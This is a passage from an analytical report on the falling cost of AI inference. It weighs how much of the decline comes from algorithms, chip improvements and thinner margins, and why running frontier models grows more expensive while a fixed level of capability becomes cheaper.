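| Competition | 1.15× | 9% | 2.5× | 37% |
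| Total | 5.3× | 100% | 11.7× | 100% |

These are shares of the rate of decline, calculated with logarithms so that the order in which the savings arrive doesn't matter. The dollars saved by each factor do depend on the order. For a task that costs $1.00, hardware that cuts the cost by 30% saves 30 cents if it comes first. If it comes after the other two factors have cut the cost to 27 cents, it saves only 8 cents.

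The study's text defines competition as the decline for closed models divided by the decline for open ones, but its tables report only all models and open models. The shares above therefore use all models in place of closed ones, which probably makes competition look smaller because "all models" includes the open ones. SWE-bench Verified has no decomposition because Epoch AI had tested almost no open models on it.

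The two estimates for algorithms, 3.2× and 3.3×, are close, but that may be luck, because their 90% intervals are wide (1.5× to 6.8× and 1.4× to 7.9×). At the bottom of those ranges, algorithms would contribute about as much as hardware.

The competition figures are harder to believe. A seller charges the same price per token for science questions and mathematics problems, so a general cut in margins should lower both costs by a similar factor. Yet the method gives 1.15× for science and 2.5× for mathematics. The two samples contain different models, which may explain some of the gap. Closed developers may also have improved faster than open ones at solving mathematics problems cheaply, and the method would count that technical progress as competition.

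### Do open-model prices follow costs?

The estimate for open models depends heavily on which models are sampled. When Gundlach and colleagues include open models that were never on the price-performance frontier, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score falls only 1.2× a year, with an interval from 0.6× to 2.4×. Dividing by 1.43 to remove hardware's contribution leaves 0.85× for algorithms, which taken literally means that open models became less efficient. On the mock AIME, including these models lowers the algorithmic figure from 3.3× to 1.9×.

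Many developers had goals other than a low cost on these tests, so the results don't show that algorithms got worse. But the frontier sample is biased toward showing improvement. A model stays in it only if no earlier model beats it on both score and cost. Poor early models have few predecessors, so most of them stay, while equally poor later ones drop out. Even if models varied at random around an unchanging average, those left in the sample would seem to get cheaper over time. The 3× figure therefore describes the best offers on the market and probably overstates their improvement somewhat.

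Open-model prices also include more than running costs. In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues noticed that the developers of open models often charge much more than other hosts for the same model, perhaps because customers trust them to run it properly. The group uses the lowest available price to limit this problem. They acknowledged in a reply to a reader that many hosts also consider response speed when setting prices, and said they knew of no data that would settle how closely prices follow costs. If hosts' margins shrank over the period studied, the resulting price drop would be counted as algorithmic progress.

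The earlier analysis by Gundlach and colleagues is still useful because it removed the effect of hardware in a different way. It compared prices of old and new models from nearly the same time, in May and July 2025. Hosts ran all of them on 2025 hardware, so price differences should come from the models and the software. The cheapest open models in each band of MMLU-Pro scores became 7× to 28× cheaper per year of release date, with a geometric mean of 11.8×. A regression on all open models with middling scores gave only 3× to 4×.

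The lower result agrees with the later study's 3×, and there are two reasons to distrust the higher one. It is based on token prices, which don't account for the longer answers of newer models. An old model with few remaining customers also has to run in small batches, which raises the cost of each token regardless of the model's design.

### What counts as an algorithm

"Algorithmic" has a broad meaning here. Gundlach and colleagues include better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. The earlier analysis adds lower-precision numbers and better scheduling of requests, neither of which necessarily reduces the number of arithmetic operations. Large hosts may also have lower costs because they serve more customers, though Gundlach and colleagues doubt that this matters much for the cheap hosts in their data.

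The remainder doesn't show which of these contributed most. The earlier analysis partly separates them by treating the price of a token as the number of active parameters multiplied by the cost per active parameter. Distillation, longer training and mixtures of experts reduce the number of active parameters, while speculative decoding and better use of the KV cache reduce the cost of each one. Among high-scoring models, the cost per active parameter fell relatively slowly, which suggests that most of their price decline came from using fewer parameters for each token.

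Counting distillation as part of the decline makes sense for a customer, who pays less whatever the reason. The choice matters more to someone forecasting AI progress, because a distilled model depends on a larger one that another team may have spent a great deal to train, and the small model's price doesn't have to cover that expense.

### How much have chips improved?

The hardware figure comes from a 2024 Epoch AI data insight by Robi Rahman, "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year". At that rate, a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation after a year, so the cost of a fixed amount falls by 23%. But Gundlach and colleagues use a 30% fall in cost, which is equivalent to 1.43 times as much computation per dollar. Using 1.3× instead raises the algorithmic remainder to 3.5× on GPQA Diamond and 3.6× on the mock AIME, and its share to 76% and 52%, respectively. These changes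 are small compared with the width of the intervals.

The hardware figure measures computation per dollar, which leaves out memory speed and communication between chips, both of which also affect the cost of serving a model. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to account for these factors as well as arithmetic.

Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) uses the index to estimate that Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agentic work, in which a model takes many steps and must keep track of a long history. The GB300 does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Some of the difference comes from connecting 72 chips closely instead of eight, which multiplies the estimated capacity of each chip by about 1.9 even for chips of the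 same generation.

Li then combined the index with data on chip sales. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that total capacity for agentic work grew 4.6×, while total 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. Neither number measures a fall in cost, because total capacity also grows when companies buy more chips, and they have been buying many. The same is true of two other Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, and Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total available computing power has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022.

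Capacity per chip is closer to what a customer cares about, but newer chips usually cost more. Nexithon Technologies quotes approximate figures from Amazon's cloud business comparing several Nvidia chips with the small L4. The H100 has 3.5 times the L4's throughput at 3.0 times the cost, and the newer H200 has 3.8 times the throughput at 3.5 times the cost. On those numbers, switching from an H100 to an H200 gives 9% more output for 17% more money, so each token costs about 7% more.

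| Measure | Estimate | What it leaves out or mixes in |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity for agentic work | 4.6× in a year | Includes purchases of additional chips |
| Total 8-bit computing capacity | 2.6× in the same year | Includes purchases of additional chips |
| Agentic capacity per chip, GB300 against H100 | 25× between the two models | Ignores the higher cost of the newer chip |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3× a year | Ignores memory and communication |

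The totals can still help to estimate capacity per dollar. The 4.6× growth in agentic capacity and the 2.6× growth in computation came from the same purchases, so dividing the first by the second cancels out spending. Agentic capacity per dollar therefore grew 1.77 times as much as computation per dollar. If computation per dollar rose 1.3×, agentic capacity per dollar rose about 2.3×.

The 2.3× hardware factor is a rough guide to what hardware may now contribute to running agents. For the MIT data, 1.3× to 1.43× is probably more accurate, though perhaps somewhat low. The MIT study ended in November 2025, a year before Li published the index, and it used short questions rather than agentic work. Hosts also keep their old chips for years. Applying 2.3× to the MIT data would overturn the study's result. On GPQA Diamond, it would leave 4.6 / 2.3 = 2.0× for algorithms, or 42% of the total decline,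 while hardware would account for 50%.

### Chips, software and models improve together

A new chip also lowers the cost of some models more than others, so no single hardware factor can be divided out for all of them. NVIDIA reports that a system of 72 GB300 chips delivers up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as a group of eight H200s when both run DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and up to 80 times as much when both run Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. These are a vendor's best cases, but the difference between the two figures has a plausible physical explanation.

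Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, so eight have about 1,130 GB. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, V4 Pro takes about 860 GB, which leaves some room for customers' KV caches. Kimi K3 takes about 1,510 GB and doesn't fit, so a host has to split it between two groups joined by slower connections. The 72 GB300 chips have more than 20,000 GB in total and can easily hold either model. The gain from the new system therefore depends on the model's size, and should be far lower for a small model that fits comfortably on one chip.

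The size of the hardware gain also depends on the unit. In a test described in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once and an H200 ran 1.4, a 41-fold difference per chip. The difference per megawatt was 24-fold. The relevant unit for dividing the decline between algorithms and hardware is cost per token, which NVIDIA claims fell by up to 10×.

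The gain from new hardware also depends on the speed each customer gets. In results given by Nexithon Technologies, Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system produced about 48,900 tokens per second in total with 1,536 simultaneous requests, but only 32 per second for each user. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens per second and the total was about 800. Nvidia says that Vera Rubin has up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300, but that comparison is at 160 tokens per second for each user. Older systems are probably least efficient at such speeds, so the gain is likely to be smaller for customers who accept slower output.

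Software also makes it harder to separate algorithmic gains from hardware gains because it keeps improving after a chip goes on sale. In one test with DeepSeek-R1, Nvidia raised the output of its GB300 systems by up to 2.7 times in six months through software alone, which cut the cost per token by more than 60%, according to taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. Under the MIT method, this would count as algorithmic progress because the chip didn't change. But a buyer who compared a GB300 running the latest software with an H100 as it performed years ago would attribute the same improvement to hardware.

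Some improvements depend on both algorithms and hardware. WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider, tested a server with eight Nvidia chips on real coding sessions. Nexithon Technologies reports that adding shared storage for earlier text raised the server's output per hour of chip time 3.7-fold, though WEKA has an interest in that result because it sells storage. Without the storage, 60% of the server's input processing went to text it had already processed. The saving required both extra disks and software to manage them, so attributing it entirely to hardware or algorithms would be arbitrary.

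### Measuring energy instead of prices

Energy use, unlike price, doesn't depend on company margins. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measures how accurate AI models running on local machines are for the power they use. It finds a 3.1-fold gain from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant.

Gundlach and colleagues cite this 3.1× figure as similar to their own estimate of 3× a year, but it built up over about two years, or roughly 1.8× a year. In their conclusion, they compare the same study with a decline of 1.7× a year, which is a closer match.

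The slower rate is consistent with the MIT estimate, because 1.8× is within both of its intervals and the two studies measure different things. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so a model that improves from 45% to 90% at the same power only doubles its accuracy per watt. Reaching 90% with the older models might have taken ten times the energy, or been impossible, so comparing the energy needed to reach a fixed score could show a much larger gain. Still, *Intelligence per Watt* is better evidence that models improved independently of chips than of a rate of 3× a year.

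### Training costs and catching up

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the study mentioned earlier of models from 2012 to 2023, gives the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress. It estimates that the computation needed for pre-training fell by about 3× a year. The MIT estimate is similar, but it measures the falling cost of inference rather than the computation needed for training.

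Gundlach and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the number of parameters grows with the square root of training computation. If better methods cut the training computation needed for a given score by a factor of 3, the model's size and the arithmetic for each token both fall by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. A 3× yearly gain in inference efficiency therefore also requires other changes, such as training small models for longer.

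Some calculations for more recent models give much faster declines in the computation needed for training. They apply the fixed-threshold method to Epoch AI's estimates of training computation, instead of to prices, for twelve scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For models released from March 2023 to September 2025, the median reduction is 16× a year, and an average that gives more weight to the scores with better data is 57× a year.

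The individual rates range from about 2× to 30,000× a year, a sign of how little data supports each one. The highest rate comes from a score that xAI's Grok 3 reached first and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with far less estimated computation. Training methods could not plausibly have improved that much in a week. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which took unusually large amounts of computation, lowers the average to 44× but doesn't change the median.

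There are other reasons to prefer a lower number. Weaker models from before GPT-4 are missing from the data, so reductions are measured from GPT-4 even for scores far below its own, which makes them look too large. Newer models may have had more preparation for the benchmarks. Many also reason at length, which replaces some training computation with extra computation for every answer. Ho and colleagues tried a similar calculation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and got reductions of 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10× a year. They considered the method unreliable and put the result in an appendix.

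Even 10× is much faster than the older estimate of 3×. The older estimate is lower partly because Ho and colleagues' 2024 study covered only pre-training, so it missed improvements in the later stages, when developers teach models to reason. The higher rates also measure how quickly developers can catch up with a model that already exists, which can be easier than advancing the frontier.

A developer who is catching up can train on the leading model's answers. Suppose the first model to reach a score takes 100 units of computation to train, and a year later a rival matches it with 5 units by using the first model as a teacher. The measured reduction is 20×. If the rival would have needed 40 units without the teacher, methods that don't need a teacher account for a 2.5× reduction. The remaining factor of 8 comes from access to the teacher, which a developer at the frontier doesn't have because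 there is no better model to learn from.

Followers also know that the score is attainable, and often know roughly how the leader reached it, so they can avoid some of the leader's failed experiments. The leader may have used more computation than necessary because being first was worth the expense. A follower can also concentrate on the skills the benchmark tests, while a company building a new frontier model usually wants it to be good at everything.

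Measuring progress at the frontier instead requires comparing models trained with the same amount of computation at different dates. *Is there "secret sauce" in large language model development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) controls for training computation to isolate the effect of time. Zhang and colleagues' study of open models, described earlier, also held computation fixed and found clear progress only in mathematics. That result is compatible with rapid catching up on a broad index if much of the catching up comes from mathematics, programming and learning from stronger models.

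Cheaper training doesn't guarantee cheaper use either. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training computation. That is equivalent to a reduction of about 40× a year. But the new model cost about as much per token and wrote many more tokens for each answer, so customers paid more to use it.

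## How much of the decline comes from thinner margins and price competition?

Thinner margins are unlikely to be the main reason for the long decline in prices. They can explain a one-time fall of about three- to fivefold, which could be much of one year's decline but only a small part of three years'. Competition clearly set off some sudden price cuts, especially in China in 2024. But the limited evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that both kept more of their revenue after computing costs in 2025 and early 2026 than before.

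### What a thinner margin does to a price

The gross margin on inference is the share of revenue that remains after the cost of running the model for customers:

margin = (price − serving cost) / price

which gives

price = serving cost / (1 − margin)

Suppose a million tokens cost $1 to serve. At an 80% margin the seller charges $5.00, and at a 40% margin $1.67. The price falls threefold although the cost hasn't changed. Here is what happens if the seller tries to do it again:

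| | Price per million tokens | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $5.00 | 80% |
| After one threefold cut | $1.67 | 40% |
| After two | $0.56 | −80% |
| After three | $0.19 | −440% |

After the second cut, the seller loses 80 cents on every dollar of sales. If its costs stay the same, a company that starts with an 80% margin can cut its price to one-fifth of the original before it starts losing money.

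The share of the decline that thinner margins can explain depends on the period. If the price of reaching a fixed score falls 13× a year, a margin cut that lowers the price fivefold could account for 63% of the first year's decline on a log scale. Over three years the price would fall about 2,200-fold, and the same cut would account for 21%.

### Price cuts under competition

The clearest case of competition lowering prices is the Chinese price war of May 2024. Early that month, DeepSeek released its V2 model at 1 yuan (about $0.14) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. ByteDance undercut DeepSeek's input price with a model at 0.8 yuan. On 21 May, Alibaba cut the input price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free the same day.

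Alibaba's serving costs can't have dropped 40-fold overnight, though the company may not have passed on earlier savings until then. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview that July that his company had priced V2 slightly above cost and that larger rivals with higher costs had matched it at a loss. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but V2 did introduce the compressed KV cache described earlier. The price war therefore probably began with a real technical saving and spread as companies without that saving accepted thinner margins.

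Outside China the evidence is less direct. Gundlach and colleagues found a sudden price drop among closed models that score between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond, but no matching drop among open ones. They suspect competition caused it, because a technical advance should reach open models too. Their guess is reasonable, but a single closed developer with a better small model could produce the same pattern.

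Open-weight models put a more lasting limit on closed developers' margins. In November 2025, open models made up most of the low- and mid-priced part of the price-performance frontier on GPQA Diamond, while closed models made up the high-scoring end. A closed developer can therefore charge a large premium only for what open models can't yet do, and that range has been narrowing. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the technology research firm Sacra, American hosts such as Fireworks now offer the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, and the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier Kimi.

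Developers of closed models rarely reprice a model that is already on sale. Gundlach and colleagues found only one instance in their data. In a well-known example, OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% in June 2025 and said that the model was the same but the serving software had improved. More often, the developer releases a new version at a lower price. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $25 per million output tokens in July 2026, and its successor, Opus 5.5, costs $20. This makes margins hard to study, because a new model changes both the price and the serving cost, and outsiders see only the price.

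In the amended prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic estimated that lower prices on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so without the lower prices and discounts it would have been about 3.5% higher if customers had bought the same amount.

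That is far smaller than the 47% quarterly decline Roodman reports in the cost of a fixed score. But Anthropic's figure covers only its own products, most of which customers buy because they are new and capable, while Roodman's tracks the cheapest model from any seller.

### What the sellers' accounts show

"Margin" has no single meaning in reporting on AI companies, and published figures for the same company can differ by 40 points or more.

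In March 2025, DeepSeek published the costs of serving its V3 and R1 models for one day. It had used an average of 1,814 Nvidia H800 chips, which cost $87,072 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. The models had processed 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion were cached, and written 168 billion output tokens. At R1's list prices, these tokens would have brought in $562,027. DeepSeek described the result as a profit of 545%, measured against cost, which is equivalent to a gross margin of 85%.

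The revenue was hypothetical. DeepSeek acknowledged that it earned much less, because V3 was priced lower than R1, its website and app were free, and it gave discounts at night. At V3's list prices, the same tokens would have brought in about $281,000, for a margin of 69%. The costs exclude training, research and staff. Even so, the figures are good evidence that DeepSeek could sell V3 at $0.48 per million tokens, among the lowest prices of the time for a model that good, without losing money on each million.

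The technology news site The Information reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, rose from about 35% in January 2024 to 52% at the end of that year and about 70% in October 2025. The margin excludes the costs of training and of serving free users. If these figures are right, OpenAI went from charging about 1.5 times its serving costs to about 3.3 times. The factor by which its costs fell for the same work must then be about twice the factor for its prices, at least on average across subscriptions and token sales.

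A later report in The Information put OpenAI's adjusted gross margin at 33% for 2025, down from 40% in 2024. It fell partly because OpenAI had to buy expensive computing power at short notice. Free users are the most likely reason this margin is lower than the one in the first report, because serving them costs money and brings in little. The two margins moved in opposite directions, and only the first compares what paying customers are charged with the cost of serving just those customers.

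Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus allows a firmer calculation, though it doesn't separate the cost of serving models from the cost of training them. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in early 2025, and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. The third-quarter figure was $1.72. Sacra warns that this ratio doesn't establish a gross margin.

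It does set a lower limit, however. Anthropic had 52% of its revenue left after all computing costs in the second quarter and 42% in the third. Some of that computing was for training, so the share left after the cost of serving customers alone must have been higher. In June, before these accounts were public, PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%. That now looks too low unless it includes substantial costs besides computing.

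Palazzolo's headline, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives the other extreme. At that margin, serving costs would take only 15% of second-quarter revenue, or about $1.7 billion. That is less than a third of the $5.6 billion that Anthropic spent on computing, so training and research would have to account for the rest. This is possible for a company that releases models as often as Anthropic does, but the totals aren't enough to confirm it.

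| Company and period | Measure | Result | Costs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, one day in February 2025 | Hypothetical gross margin | 85% at R1 prices, 69% at V3 prices | Chip rental for serving |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Compute margin | About 70% | Serving paying users |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Adjusted gross margin | 33% | Broader; probably includes free users |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Revenue left after computing | 52% | All computing, including training |
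| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Revenue left after computing | 42% | All computing, including training |

### Do investors pay for the decline?

AI companies have lost a great deal of money, so investors may be subsidizing low prices for customers. Nils H. Lehr raised this objection in a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, suggesting that the companies' losses be added back to their prices. Lehr expected the resulting curve to be much flatter. According to PitchBook, any single price cut reduces the seller's gross margin unless better hardware or fuller use of the chips offsets it.

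MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that the second quarter of 2026 was the only profitable one of Anthropic's last seven. But losses don't by themselves make prices fall faster. If a company always charges half of what its service costs to provide, its price falls exactly as fast as its costs. A subsidy makes prices fall faster only while it grows as a share of the price.

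Anthropic's subsidy shrank between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. A rough version of Lehr's correction replaces Anthropic's actual prices with the prices at which its revenue would have equaled its computing costs. Those prices were 2.5 times the actual ones in early 2025 (1 / 0.40) and 0.48 times in the second quarter of 2026 (1 / 2.08). The correction therefore makes the price decline over that period about five times larger, the opposite of what Lehr expected. The factor of five overstates the improvement in serving costs, because Anthropic also spread its training costs over far more sales. Anthropic also sells some of the most expensive models on the market, so its accounts are weak evidence about the companies that set record-low prices.

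Independent hosts' prices are a better test of whether models are sold at a loss. A host that only rents out open-weight models has no model of its own to promote, so it has less reason to sell below cost. In Epoch AI's data, the median host charged $0.72 per million tokens for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Erdil's model of serving costs gives $0.37 per million output tokens for a Llama of this size, or about $0.19 for the usual blend of input and output if input costs a third as much. If the chips were idle half the time, the blended cost would double to about $0.37, which is still about half the price, so the host wouldn't need a subsidy to charge it.

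The price of a given GPQA Diamond score also fell 4.6× a year among open models on the price-performance frontier, or about 11-fold over the 19 months of the MIT data. If hosts had started by charging almost four times their costs, Erdil's figure for fully busy chips, and ended with no margin at all, that would explain a fall of slightly under fourfold. Cheaper serving would have to account for the remaining factor of nearly three.

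The objection can apply to independent hosts too, since many have investors of their own and may sell cheaply to attract customers. Gundlach and colleagues removed models listed at a price of zero, which they took to be promotions, but their data would still include prices slightly below cost. The objection is most convincing for large companies that sell other products. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* notes that China's leading AI companies also earn money from their models indirectly, through cloud services and advertising. Alibaba or Baidu could sell tokens cheaply to win cloud customers. Free chatbots are subsidized almost by definition, but the studies of falling prices don't include them.

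### What pushes prices up in 2026

A shortage of computing power has raised Anthropic's costs. About half of its $9.9 billion computing bill in the third quarter, $5.0 billion, came from short-term deals, which its prospectus describes as costing "significantly more" than comparable long-term ones (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The prospectus doesn't disclose the premium, but a premium of about 50% would alone explain why revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72.

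Anthropic absorbed this pressure. It lowered prices in the same quarter, and its operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and charitable gifts, fell from 19% to 15%. OpenAI has also cut its token prices aggressively, according to Sacra, and many companies buy from both and move work between them. This is the best recent evidence of competition reducing a margin, though it covers only one quarter and Anthropic expects to replace the short-term deals with cheaper capacity.

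Memory is also in short supply. The shortage raises the cost of output tokens in particular, because the speed of high-bandwidth memory limits how fast a chip can generate them. Epoch AI estimates that this memory makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. A 50% increase in its price would raise component costs by about 32%. Servers are about 60% of the cost of owning a large data centre, so even if server prices rose by the full 32%, computing would cost only about 19% more. Efficiency gains would offset that in about a month if task costs kept falling at their average rate.

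Prices of existing models sometimes rise, but most known examples predate these shortages. In February 2025, DeepSeek ended an introductory offer on V3 and raised the output price from $0.28 to $1.10 per million tokens. That June, Google doubled the input price of Gemini 2.5 Flash to $0.30 and set a single output price of $2.50, up from $0.60 without reasoning and down from $3.50 with it. Threshold studies miss such increases because they record only new low prices.

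### What a short-lived premium does to the next model

The faster rivals compete away the premium on a new level of performance, the less a model can earn back. Suppose a new model earns $100 million a month above its running costs at first, and that this amount then shrinks at the same rate as the market price of its performance. If it shrinks by a factor of F a year, the model earns in total

$100 million × 12 / ln F

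At the 75× annual decline that Roodman and Bye report for newly reached scores, total earnings are about $280 million, less than three months of the initial earnings. At 4.7× a year, they would be about $780 million. A model that cost $500 million to train would therefore recover that cost only at the slower rate of decline. The example holds the number of customers fixed, so growing sales could change the answer.

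One view is that this speeds up the race. In the 75× example, the premium has shrunk by 88% after six months, so a developer loses very little by replacing its own model. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that, in general, a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a competitive firm does, because the invention partly replaces the monopolist's existing profits. Anthropic's sales are consistent with this view. More than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models it had released in the six months before September, and Lorica argues that the company can't easily slow down, because cutting research would give competitors an opening.

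The opposing view is that such short-lived premiums discourage innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued that the prospect of temporary monopoly profits pays for innovation, and a premium that lasts weeks pays for very little. Lorica similarly argues that each expensive generation has to create enough new demand to justify its cost. Followers that can train on the leader's outputs also have lower costs, which is another reason to let someone else go first.

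So far, spending supports the first view. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's computing budget is growing about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×. But spending reflects what the companies and their investors expect to earn, and the returns on the newest commitments won't be known for years. MarketWatch reports that PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes estimated Anthropic would be worth $1.27 trillion instead of $1.42 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue didn't keep up. Its commitments for that period already total $447.5 billion.

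Those commitments could also affect future prices. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of computing contracts in the October prospectus, about 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. If demand fell short, Anthropic would still owe that money, so it would lose less by selling tokens below their full cost than by leaving the chips idle. Prices could then fall quickly for a while without any improvement in the technology.

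## Why does using the best models cost more while earlier capability gets cheaper?

Reaching a fixed score gets cheaper every year, but the best score keeps rising, and each new record usually takes far more computation than the last. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3× to 18× a year on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and the mock AIME, the same three benchmarks on which they found that any given score was becoming cheaper. Total spending can grow even faster because people are giving models more and longer tasks.

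### Both trends in one example

Suppose that the price of any given score falls tenfold a year, and that each new record costs 50 times as much as the previous one if a customer buys both on the same day. In this invented case, the cost per task would be:

| Score | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.00 (record) | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| 70% | – | $5.00 (record) | $0.50 |
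| 85% | – | – | $25.00 (record) |

Every row falls tenfold a year, yet the price of the record rises fivefold. In general,

annual growth in the cost of the record = M / F

where M is how many times more the new record costs than the old one on the same day, and F is the annual reduction factor for a fixed score. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which M is 100 and F is 10, so the record becomes ten times dearer. If F is between 5 and 10, their measured range of 3× to 18× implies that M is somewhere between 15 and 180.

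According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, Artificial Analysis paid $109 to run seven benchmarks on GPT-4o and $2,767, about 25 times as much, to run them on o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. The number of tokens rose eightfold, from 5.5 million to 44 million, and a higher average price per token accounts for the remaining factor of three. But o3-mini, which slightly outscored o1 on AIME in Erol and colleagues' data, cost $345 to test at its highest setting.

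The 3× to 18× range is rough because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark. Not every new leader costs more than the last. GPT-6 Astra, for example, tied for first place on the Intelligence Index at about 40% of its rival's cost per task.

### How fast is progress at a fixed cost?

Gundlach and colleagues also asked how much of the rise in scores came with higher spending. They fitted the trend in scores twice, first against time alone and then against time and the cost of running the benchmark:

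logit(score) = α + β × time

logit(score) = α + β′ × time + γ × log(cost)

If β′ is much smaller than β, much of the apparent progress came from models that cost more to run. For models on the price-performance frontier, the results were:

| Benchmark | β, cost free to rise | β′, cost held fixed | Score a year after 50%, cost free to rise | Score a year after 50%, cost held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
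| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 79% | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 75% | 71% |
| Mock AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 93% | 90% |

The last two columns show the coefficients as percentages. On GPQA Diamond, progress at a fixed cost was about half as fast as overall progress. On the other two benchmarks, the slowdown was smaller than the statistical uncertainty in the estimates.

The coefficients suggest that extra spending helps no less with mathematics and programming than with science. The gap between β and β′ equals γ multiplied by the growth in the logarithm of cost. For GPQA Diamond, γ is 0.57 per tenfold increase in cost (the published results are consistent only if the logarithm is base 10), so the gap of 0.62 means the cost of running these models grew about 12-fold a year. On the mock AIME, γ is much larger, at 1.5, but costs only about doubled each year. The models that were good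 value at mathematics improved a great deal without becoming much more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be the reason, since it can improve a model without directly raising the cost of using it.

A second comparison for GPQA Diamond gives a smaller effect. The seven record-holders improved at a rate of 1.00 a year, so the cost-adjusted rate of 0.68 was about a third lower rather than half. Among those seven models, adding cost to the equation made no difference. Seven models are too few to overturn a result from 53 observations, but they are a reason to treat "half" as approximate.

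Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily account for half of the progress, because larger models also cost more to run and the equation doesn't separate the two effects. Gains from longer reasoning can also count as progress at a fixed cost, because the same budget buys more tokens each year. If the price per token falls fivefold, a model can reason for five times as long at the same cost.

The best GPQA Diamond scores within a small fixed budget had levelled off by late 2025, but that plateau doesn't seem to have lasted. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 75% at a cost that Roodman and Bye report as $0.0004 per question, which comes to about 8 cents for all 198 questions.

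### Does reinforcement learning bring a lasting cost?

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues that reinforcement learning (RL) improves models mostly by teaching them to use longer reasoning. In one early example, RL training gave a modest gain when answer length was held fixed, and most of the improvement came from letting the model reason about 30 times as long. The training added perhaps 1% to the cost of building the model, but the longer reasoning made each answer cost about 30 times as much. A developer can spread the training cost over more customers but must pay for the reasoning every time the model is used.

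Ord then compares reasoning at the time of answering with RL training, using two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1. Roughly 100 times as much computation for reasoning raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a similar increase in RL training raised it from about 33% to 66%. The gain from RL training was about half as large, so Ord estimates that it would take 10,000 times as much RL training to match the gain from 100 times as much reasoning.

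Developers could accept such poor returns because they started with very little RL. If RL grows from 1% to 10% of the computation used in pre-training, total training computation rises only from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pre-training amount. Once RL uses as much computation as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount. In October 2025, Ord thought that the leading companies were close to that point, and that longer reasoning would then be the main remaining way to get better results from more computation.

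Jean-Stanislas Denain replied four months later in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Denain agrees that RL makes harder tasks possible largely by letting models work for longer, and that the first users pay heavily for this, but disagrees with Ord about how long the high cost lasts. Ord's cost comparison used only models that were the best available at their release, so it couldn't show how cheap the same ability became later.

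Denain's main example is FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at its high reasoning setting to solve roughly 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at its low setting with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so using almost nine times fewer of them cut the cost only threefold. A threefold drop over eight months is equivalent to about 5× a year, the bottom of Denain's 5× to 10× range for the general trend.

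Some of Ord's own evidence supports this reply. Ord notes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same results on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. Ord considers this improvement small for what may have been ten times as much RL training. But a customer who was satisfied with o3 can switch to GPT-5 and use about two-thirds fewer tokens on every later task.

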